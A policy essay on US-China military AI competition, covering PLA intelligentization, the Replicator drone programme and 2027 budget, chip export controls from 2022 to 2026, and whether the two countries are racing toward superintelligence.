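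Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) divide military modernisation into mechanisation, "informatization" (computers and networks) and "intelligentization", in which AI would be as central to fighting as information technology is now. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the PLA's main science commission, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" In October 2017, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress to speed up military intelligentization. China's 2019 defence white paper, quoted by War on the Rocks, said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

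China had been looking for weak points in American forces since the 1990s, when its leader Jiang Zemin asked for the weapons that "the enemy is most fearful of". Those efforts helped produce the missiles and air defences that worried Work. A history that starts in 2014 makes China look as if it was responding to America, but starting in the 1990s reverses that impression.

It is harder to tell whether China wants to match the United States or overtake it. The study of 140 articles found that the writers mostly wanted to catch up. Kania, who also drew on official plans and senior officers' speeches, thought the PLA wanted to overtake. A review of 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese defence scholars saw AI as a chance to "catch up to or surpass" the United States. Officers asking for money have reason to stress how far behind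 they are, and leaders have reason to promise victory, so neither group's statements are a reliable guide to what would satisfy Beijing.

### Replicator and China's wish list

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, with Eric Schmidt as chairman. Its 2021 report included a chapter on the risks of AI in war and predicted that Russia and China would test their systems less rigorously than the United States and field some that "may be unsafe or unreliable". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes the passage. If Chinese officials think the same about the United States, each side has a reason to test its own systems less rigorously.

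In August 2023 the deputy secretary of defence, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. She said it would help America overcome China's "biggest advantage, which is mass", meaning its numbers of ships, missiles and people. Replicator was therefore a response to the size of China's forces rather than to Chinese AI. It struggled to meet its targets, and in late 2025 the Pentagon moved it to the command in charge of special forces, according to DroneXL (2026). Its successor is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

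In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA had published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others concerned facial recognition, deepfakes and security at Chinese bases. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. None was for a major weapon.

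The PLA published these requests to attract bids from companies that had not worked with it before. This supports Meserole's argument that commercial development reveals something about a rival, and here it also revealed military uses. But the documents have since disappeared from the internet. Probasco and colleagues drew mostly competitive lessons from them, advising Washington to invest in deception and in countering Chinese sensors, and to buy weapons faster. The documents also led them to recommend talks on AI that advises commanders.

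### Reaction or modernisation?

Most of these moves were partly a reaction to the rival and partly modernisation. Even a programme already under way may have grown bigger or faster because of the rival.

| Move | Signs of reaction to the rival | Signs that it would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Third Offset, 2014** | Strong. Its leaders wanted to offset Chinese and Russian missiles and air defences. | Commercial AI was improving, and two long wars seemed to be ending. |
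| **China's AI plan, 2017** | Moderate. AlphaGo and the White House documents added urgency. | Strong. China had funded AI research since the 1980s and wanted the economic benefits. |
| **Intelligentization, from 2017** | Moderate. PLA writers measured themselves against America. | Strong. It was the next stage of a long modernisation. |
| **US commission's report, 2021** | Strong. It was largely about how to compete. | Some. The Pentagon needed better ways to test AI whatever China did. |
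| **Replicator, 2023** | Strong, but the reaction was to Chinese ships and missiles. | Cheap drones had already proved useful in Ukraine. |
| **PLA requests, 2023–24** | Strong for sensors aimed at American ships. | Strong for surveillance and base security. |
| **US drone budget, 2026** | Moderate. China was one of several named adversaries. | Strong. Officials pointed to drone warfare in general. |

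The PLA has its own reasons to want AI, and would probably have wanted most of its new systems even if AlphaGo had lost. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA, which has not fought a major war since 1979, sees software that advises commanders as a way to make up for weak officers. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, noted that the new systems built on existing Chinese strengths in drones and missiles.

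The war in Ukraine makes it harder to tell whether the American and Chinese programmes are responding to each other, because both armed forces could learn the same lesson from it and expand at the same time. Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026) describes Chinese analysts studying how AI has sped up recent conflicts. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said when he presented its drone request in April 2026 that drones were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026), which would be a reason to buy them even if China bought none.

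### Scharre's case against calling it an arms race

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at CNAS, argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. His first reason, which Horowitz also gave, was that AI is an enabling technology. Countries may compete to adopt it throughout their economies, and he thought the civilian benefits might matter more than the weapons in the long run.

Scharre's second reason was the level of spending. He took his thresholds from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace, which put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent and sometimes 20 to 25. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

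The 0.7 per cent share shows that AI could not have been driving American defence spending, but it covers only one year and does not show how fast AI spending was growing. If the share had doubled every year, it would have reached 5.6 per cent after three years. Scharre acknowledged that the estimate was crude, since nobody can count algorithms the way they count ships.

Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous, and called it a security dilemma. One danger was that each side might automate more just to keep up with the other's speed, until neither had much control over a war. Robert Work had asked in 2016 what America should do if its rivals let machines make decisions faster than people could, "even if they're bad". Scharre compared the danger to automated trading, which has contributed to sudden market crashes. Regulators can make exchanges stop trading when prices move too fast,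 but no authority can make armies stop fighting.

The other danger was that armed forces would cut corners on testing. Scharre's example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The United States was not racing China to build the Osprey, so the case shows that deadlines alone can lead a programme to skip tests, and a rival gives officials another reason to set them. Scharre wanted leaders to stop talking about an AI arms race because such talk might encourage the shortcuts he feared.

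His worry about testing has become more pressing. The office that took over Replicator mainly tested and evaluated drones in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon now wants it to spend tens of billions of dollars. The Wall Street Journal revealed in September 2025 that Replicator had suffered a series of test failures. Those failures are evidence that the programme was testing its systems, but they don't show whether the Pentagon will wait for better results before it buys in bulk.

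### What the 2027 budget changes

The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, is much larger than the one Scharre examined. It includes $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The autonomous warfare group would receive $54.6 billion of that, up from $225.9 million the year before.

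Most of this depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. Breaking Defense (2026) called the plan a bet. About $1 billion of the group's money is in the regular budget, according to Puresource News, so the request looks very different if the bet fails:

| | With reconciliation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Total defence request** | $1.5 trillion, 42% above fiscal 2026 | $1.15 trillion, about 9% above fiscal 2026 |
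| **Autonomous warfare group** | $54.6 billion, about 240 times its 2026 budget | About $1 billion, a little over 4 times its 2026 budget |
| **The group's share of the total** | 3.6% | 0.1% |

American spending easily passes Wallace's threshold in the first column but falls just short in the second, even before adjusting for inflation. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion through reconciliation for autonomous and robotic systems.

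The Pentagon might buy many of the drones even if reconciliation fails. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June that it would then have to decide how many "exquisite weapons" to give up for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Wallace's test would not detect such a switch because it measures total spending.

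The budget undermines Scharre's claim that spending is small, but the comparison is rough because his $5 billion covered AI research, while the new request also pays for airframes and supplies. Drones don't account for the rest of the increase. Janes reports that the request would raise the army's budget by 23.9 per cent, the navy's by 26 per cent and the air force's by 33.6 per cent. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China to justify the committee's version. It calls the bill the largest annual investment of its kind in real terms, though only 3.22 per cent of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

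An arms race also requires a rapid build-up by the other side. China's announced defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. This is fast growth, but it is below Wallace's threshold, and the budget often grew faster in the 2000s, before discussion of intelligentization began. China probably spends more than it announces, and it publishes no total for military AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes an ambition to match or exceed American capabilities by mid-century, a timeline that does not suggest a crash programme. It also finds that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise how hard it will be to integrate AI. On this evidence, the United States is attempting an unusually fast build-up in drones, but there is no good evidence yet that China is matching its pace.

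### Showing weapons in public

Meserole hoped that public demonstrations would make it clearer how each side might use AI. His example was a Chinese navy test of more than 50 drones in June 2018. The test closely resembles the "shark swarm" of robotic boats that Kania describes in her Hoover essay. She attributes the swarm to Yunzhou-Tech, a private company, and says only that the navy might acquire it. If this was the same event, it showed what a Chinese company could sell and revealed less about the navy's plans than Meserole thought.

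CETC flew swarms of 67, 119 and then 200 drones, the last in May 2018. Another company flew 1,374 at once, a world record. Kania warned that a swarm's size was a poor guide to its capability and that observers could not tell how autonomous it was just by watching it. A drone that chooses its own route looks much the same as one following a programmed path. AI also tends to improve existing equipment in ways spectators cannot see, for example by helping a radar to recognise targets.

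An exhibit at China's Military Museum showed a drone swarm attacking an aircraft carrier. This reduced uncertainty about how China might use drones, as Meserole wanted, but it would have done little to reassure the US Navy.

On 3 September 2025 China held a much larger display, a military parade in Beijing marking 80 years since the end of the Second World War. It included several kinds of uncrewed vehicle and drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. President Trump called the ceremony beautiful and very impressive, and accused Xi on social media of conspiring against the United States with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un, who both attended. A Foreign Affairs article, summarised in ThinkTankWeekly's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), treated the parade as evidence of China's "strategic intent" to gain a battlefield advantage.

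So people who watched the parade drew conclusions about China's intentions from weapons whose capabilities they could not judge. The Pentagon did not link the parade to its drone request seven months later in its stated reasons, and it might have asked for the money anyway. But there is little sign that the display calmed anyone. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an article in the PLA's newspaper that same month said future air warfare was "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized", which could not have reassured American readers much either.

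Scharre's idea of openness is more promising. He suggested that governments explain how they test AI and spend visibly on making it safe, while keeping technical details secret. Paying for slow, thorough testing is a better sign of caution than holding a parade, because a government in a hurry would be reluctant to pay for it, whereas an aggressor would also want to advertise its power.

### Do drones favour attack or defence?

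If drones and AI make defence easier, the United States and China can both buy many of them and still be fairly safe. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition by showing what works. They think the effect on the risk of a great-power war depends partly on whether the new technology favours attackers. Chinese authors have also taken up the question, and Yuan cites an article on how military AI changes the balance between offence and defence.

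On land in Ukraine, drones have mostly helped whichever side is defending. They watch the front almost continuously, so neither army can easily gather tanks for a breakthrough without the other seeing and striking them. Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023 stalled, and Russia gained less than one per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2024 despite attacking for most of the year. Mines, trenches and artillery also explain much of this.

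Away from the front, drones have been very effective for attack. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks near air bases deep inside Russia and destroyed or damaged strategic bombers worth far more than the drones. At sea, Ukraine had hardly any warships left, but it protected its coast by using missiles and explosive robotic boats to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol.

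People still steer most of the drones in Ukraine, so the war is better evidence about cheap drones than about AI. One use of AI is to guide a drone over the last stretch to its target after jamming has cut its radio link. This guidance makes jamming a weaker defence, but it helps armies defending a trench as well as those attacking one.

A war between the United States and China would probably be fought largely at sea and in the air, perhaps over Taiwan. Drones could inflict heavy losses on a Chinese fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait, as Ukraine's robotic boats did on Russia's fleet, and equally heavy losses on approaching American carriers. In both cases they would favour the side trying to keep ships away. But China could use the same drones to protect its coast or to keep American forces away while it invaded Taiwan. In Jervis's terms, offensive and defensive forces would look alike even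 if defence had the advantage.

The raid on Russia's bombers suggests that cheap drones would give both the United States and China a reason to strike first in a crisis. Each country keeps expensive aircraft and ships at bases whose locations the other knows, and a surprise drone attack would do the most damage before they were moved. Each government would also have reason to fear that the other was about to attack.

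## Controls on AI chips since 2022

Armed forces and companies train AI on the same kinds of chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. In October 2022 the United States set out to keep these chips out of China. Meserole had warned four years earlier that strict export controls would stop countries from learning about each other's AI through the market, leave each less sure of the other's AI, and make the rivalry worse.

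### What the first rule restricted

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most US export controls, made it much harder for China to buy advanced AI chips, build supercomputers or make its own advanced chips. Exporters now needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse under a "presumption of denial" if the customer was a Chinese-owned factory making processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer. Americans also needed a licence to help such a factory.

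The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, gives mainly military reasons for the controls. It says that China used the restricted technology to produce advanced weapons, speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems and commit human rights abuses. One official also mentioned China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Beijing had published that aim in 2017, so this part of the case did not depend on uncertainty about China's goals.

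The same package included a measure to get information out of China. American officials visit foreign companies to check how they use American exports, and they need the host government's cooperation. The bureau announced that it would put a company on a list of unverified firms if the host government held up a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, the bureau could move the company to the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology much more severely. That December the bureau took about two dozen Chinese firms off the unverified list because Beijing had let the checks go ahead. The threat of losing trade had produced information that trade alone had not, a possibility Meserole doesn't consider in the essay.

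The rule covered a chip only if it was both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept the full speed of its H100 chip, slowed the connection, and sold the result to China as the H800. The bureau dropped the connection-speed test in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much slower chip whose fast memory still made it useful for running trained models.

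| Date | What Washington did | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Restricted fast, well-connected chips and the tools to make them | Lost the H100, could still buy the H800 |
| **October 2023** | Dropped the connection test | Lost the H800, could still buy the H20 |
| **December 2024** | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Found it harder to build AI chips at home |
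| **January 2025** | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | None, because the bureau never enforced it |
| **April 2025** | Required a licence for the H20 | Lost the H20 |
| **July–August 2025** | Agreed to license the H20 | Could buy the H20 again |
| **December 2025–January 2026** | Agreed to consider sales of the H200 | Could apply for a far better chip |
| **November 2026** | Restricted the renting of chips abroad and sales to five more countries | Found it harder to use American chips from outside China |

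### From the H20 to the H200

In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. On 8 December Trump announced that China could buy Nvidia's H200 chip in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news service.

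The bureau rates chips by total processing performance, roughly the number of trillion operations a chip does each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800. So within eight months of stopping sales of the H20, Washington had offered China a chip more than six times as powerful.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau would judge applications case by case for chips that scored below 21,000. A company could send China no more than half as many as it shipped to American customers. A laboratory in the United States had to test samples first, and the applicant had to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*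 reports that Trump said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, but he did not give reassuring Beijing as a reason.

The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Before then, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in a country such as Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will supply a lot of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American, because the bureau thinks chips are especially likely to leak from those countries.

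"A lot" means a combined score above 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s would reach it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, with a combined score of about 32 million, so the rule would cover some rented projects less than half that size.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for ordinary AI.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just said that Commerce was slow to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested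 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If Trump was right, Lutnick held back because he expected China to treat the step as an escalation.

### How China responded

In July 2023 China, which produces nearly all the world's gallium, announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military sensors, would need licences. The commerce ministry said it was not targeting any country, but Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, called the measure "just a start" to China's countermeasures. The evidence of retaliation is much clearer for December 2024, when Washington widened its chip controls on the 2nd and Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States the next day. In November 2025 it suspended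 the ban for about a year.

China's limits on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, had more to do with other disputes. Beijing began licensing seven of them in April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. It went much further in October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The new rules set special reviews for rare earths used to make processors of the 14-nanometre generation or newer, close to the American threshold of 2022. China also claimed authority over some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, as the United States does with American technology. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the rules for a year. Its willingness to use rare earths as a weapon was older than the chip controls, since Japan accused it of cutting off supplies during a dispute in 2010.

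The domestic chip programme is the hardest Chinese measure to describe as retaliation. China set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The second fund was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the third was 69 per cent larger than the second, so spending plans were already growing fast before the October 2022 rule and grew somewhat faster after it. The rule's effect is hard to isolate, because American restrictions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019 had already given Beijing a reason to hurry.

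China's reasons for discouraging Nvidia purchases are harder to determine. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a hidden way to track it or shut it down, which Nvidia denied. Officials then urged companies to avoid the chip, and the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended some of them. In December 2025, days after Trump offered China the H200, his AI adviser, David Sacks, said that China was "rejecting" that chip too (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). Refusing good chips hurts Chinese AI developers, so it is a poor way to punish America. It makes more sense as a way to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, a long-standing policy that American controls and boasting made easier to justify.

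So far China has responded to the November 2026 rule only with statements. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, but did not name any, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

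### What each side can see

The best-known intelligence surprise of these years came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched the best American ones at reasoning. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump said the release should be a wake-up call.

Investors and officials were surprised because they had missed public information, not because trade was blocked. In December, DeepSeek had released V3, the model underneath R1, for anyone to download. It had also published a technical report describing its methods, its 2,048 H800s and a final training run that cost under $6 million. Investors and officials had a month to read it. Policymakers later made the same mistake with the trend in software engineering scores that Meserole described to Congress.

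Outsiders could not establish how many chips DeepSeek had. The $6 million figure left out earlier experiments and the cost of buying hardware, and some analysts thought the company had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Chinese firms could buy H800s legally until October 2023, but a firm with newer chips has a strong reason to hide them. The controls therefore made Chinese hardware harder to count, although anyone could still test Chinese models.

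Estimates of China's own chip output vary even more. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private estimates were about four times as high, partly because Huawei had obtained a large stock of the silicon pieces inside its chips from TSMC, through intermediaries that hid that Huawei was the customer. Estimates also differ because analysts don't always count the same thing. Huawei's 910C contains two of these silicon pieces, so a million pieces make at most 500,000 chips.

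As with the missile gap, people with a stake in the matter tended to prefer the estimates that suited them. Officials defending the controls could cite low estimates of Chinese chip output as proof that the controls worked. High estimates were useful to Nvidia, because withholding American chips achieves little if Huawei can fill the orders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, often called Huawei a formidable competitor. Satellite photographs eventually showed that the missile gap didn't exist, but they can't show how many working chips a factory produces.

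Smuggling makes the count even less certain. CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Huang long denied the smuggling. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, his first public admission of this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

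Huang's account of Megaspeed shows how little a manufacturer may know about where its chips end up. Data centres often kept computers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up, and Nvidia inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that the chips that did reach China came from "our customers' customers' customer". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

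Washington would have learned more about China's chips from ordinary trade. Nvidia reported about $17 billion in sales to China for the financial year that ended in January 2025, but a smuggled chip appears in its accounts as a sale to some other country. Meserole was right that the controls would hide information, though he had expected them to hide AI capabilities more generally, and the information lost was about chips.

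Beijing can more easily find out what American AI can do, because American companies publish their results and sell their models around the world. It has had more trouble predicting American policy. A Chinese company planning a data centre in 2025 would have seen Washington allow H20 sales, stop them and allow them again within seven months. Attempts to solve one side's problem can also make the other's worse. American lawmakers want exporters to track where AI chips end up, and Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). These measures are unlikely to reassure Chinese officials who already suspected that the H20 contained a hidden tracker.

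### As large a lead as possible

American officials entered this competition deliberately. Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The Commerce Department used his phrase in its public briefing on the rule, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

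A government that wants the biggest possible lead values being ahead more than mutual restraint. That preference turns the first game above from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, where better information about the rival doesn't change either side's best choice. Sullivan might answer that he wanted the lead for safety, because he described China as a competitor "determined to overtake" the United States and willing to spend almost without limit. But he presented this as a fact, and a government that is sure of its rival's ambition isn't acting out of the uncertainty that Meserole described.

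Sullivan later told The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, that the plan was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition so that it did not become conflict. The controls were therefore a deliberate way to compete, but probably weren't meant to escalate the rivalry. Chinese leaders had reason to suspect a more hostile intent. In his 2022 speech, Sullivan had praised the controls on Russia as a way to harm adversaries and wear down their forces over time. Six months later, Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing and suppressing China.

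The Senate Banking Committee's December 2026 hearing was about stopping leaks, and none of the opening remarks addressed how Beijing might see the controls. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, wanted to restrain AI development but agreed with Scott on keeping American AI technology from China's armed forces.

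### Slowing China down or spurring it on

Defenders of the controls argue that China is a dangerous rival and that computing power is the one ingredient of AI that the United States can withhold. Their best evidence is that Chinese companies pay smugglers and rent chips in Malaysia, which they would hardly do if Huawei could supply enough good chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

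The gap between the two countries' models is weaker evidence. Meserole said in 2023 that Chinese models had fallen two or three years behind, and the Commerce Department estimated in May 2026 that the leading one was about eight months behind. The two figures measure different things, but they don't suggest that the controls widened the American lead. Defenders can say that China might have caught up completely without the controls, or that DeepSeek succeeded with chips bought through the loophole in the first rule. Both arguments are plausible but hard to check.

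Critics say that the controls give China a reason to do without American technology. Chinese officials had wanted that for years, but Chinese internet companies preferred Nvidia's chips, which were better and came with familiar software. Once Washington could cut off their supply at any moment, those companies had their own reason to help Huawei improve. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had gone from 95 per cent to zero. He wanted to sell there, so he had a reason to stress the loss, but Beijing's guidance against buying Nvidia's H20 chip also suggests that China is turning away from American chips.

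The timing also weakens the critics' case. Analysts who took apart a chip from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, found that the company was already working at the 7-nanometre generation in July 2022, three months before the first rule. The controls can't have started that effort, although they may have brought it more customers.

Both arguments may be true at different times, because the controls could leave China short of chips for several years but harder to pressure afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to satisfy both sides in January 2026, though by then Beijing was less interested in buying American chips. Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", which is the critics' argument, while the bureau continued to withhold the best chips, as the defenders wanted.

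### The competitive half of a compromise

Of Meserole's three options, the mixture of competition and cooperation looks closest to the US choice of which goods to control. The United States and China plainly have not cooperated fully, but full competition doesn't fit either, since the United States has offered China fairly powerful chips and the two countries still trade in many other technologies. Washington has concentrated on hardware, as Meserole recommended, and in November 2026 it formally dropped controls it had never enforced on the internal parameters of AI models.

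But the mixture was supposed to include channels for the two countries to share information about the technologies they restricted. Instead, each government demands information for its own use. American licences require lists of remote users. Companies applying for Chinese rare earths have complained that Beijing asks for production details and customer names. The incident channel agreed in 2026 is for emergencies and does not replace telling a rival roughly what a chip can do.

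Meserole wanted to keep the exchange of AI applications fairly free, but it is narrowing too. In October 2026 Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry objected, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports. Meserole had also warned against ad hoc controls, and it is hard to find a principle that explains why Washington stopped sales of the H20, then allowed them for a 15 per cent share, and then offered a chip six times better for 25 per cent.

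The policy is therefore closest to Meserole's third option, but without the cooperation, so it only partly tests his prediction about full competition. Rivalry did intensify, and each round of controls gave the other side something to respond to. But the clearest retaliation came in December 2024, the day after a new American rule was made public, so China knew what it was reacting to.

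## Whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

Washington's chip controls protect an American lead in all kinds of AI. A race to superintelligence would be narrower and more dangerous, because some people expect the first country to build it to gain power that no rival could match. Specialists disagree about whether such a race has begun, and some think talking about one could start it.

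In a stag hunt, American talk of a race could start one. If Washington wrongly concludes that Beijing is racing, it has a reason to race too, which then gives Beijing a good reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the talk would make no difference, since each side would race whatever it believed about the other. So whether Americans could talk China into a race depends on how much the two governments think winning is worth.

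### What American leaders have said

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret. AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as skilled people, and many researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after.

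The commission can only make recommendations, and a month later *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) said the idea had not yet had much influence on American military or industrial policy. Most politicians wanted to keep a general technological lead over China. A country can stay ahead in chips, drones and office software without trying to build a superintelligence.

The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to victory and has argued against regulation by invoking the fear of losing ground to competitors. In September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He added that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead.

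Trump did not explain what winning would mean, and his officials have added to the confusion by calling ordinary AI "Super Intelligence". An official in Beijing could understandably think that Washington had already joined a race to superintelligence.

American policy on AI looks less single-minded than the slogans. Rendall and colleagues take the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. That seems right, because a government that expected the next few years to decide who dominated the world would be unlikely to sell its rival good chips in return for a 25 per cent fee.

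### What China seems to want

China's published plans are ambitious, but they are mostly about AI in general rather than superintelligence. In its 2017 plan, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was about spreading AI through industry, health care, education and government.

Most specialists think these plans reflect what Chinese leaders believe. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr's essay for the American research organisation RAND, says that most reports on official Chinese thinking agree. Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, without a single moment at which China could suffer a strategic defeat. They think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the most capable model, and that free, open models can win users around the world. *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, a June 2026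 Brookings podcast, also starts from the view that the two countries have different strategies. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public.

Some evidence points the other way. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the eventual aim. Neither man speaks for the Chinese government, but most of the Americans openly trying to build superintelligence also run companies, so this is a weak reason to treat the two countries differently.

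Hu Xiaofeng's fear of falling permanently behind in military AI is also hard to dismiss, because he wrote about it in Chinese, years before the American commission made its proposal.

The shortage of chips makes China's aims harder to judge. A Chinese laboratory that concentrates on cheap, efficient models may prefer them, or it may be making do with the chips it can get. American officials can't easily tell which, partly because their own export controls contribute to the shortage.

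### Who tells the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In April 2026 he, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on technology companies and their leaders as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues cite it for two of the harms of racing, more secrecy and less cooperation on safety research.

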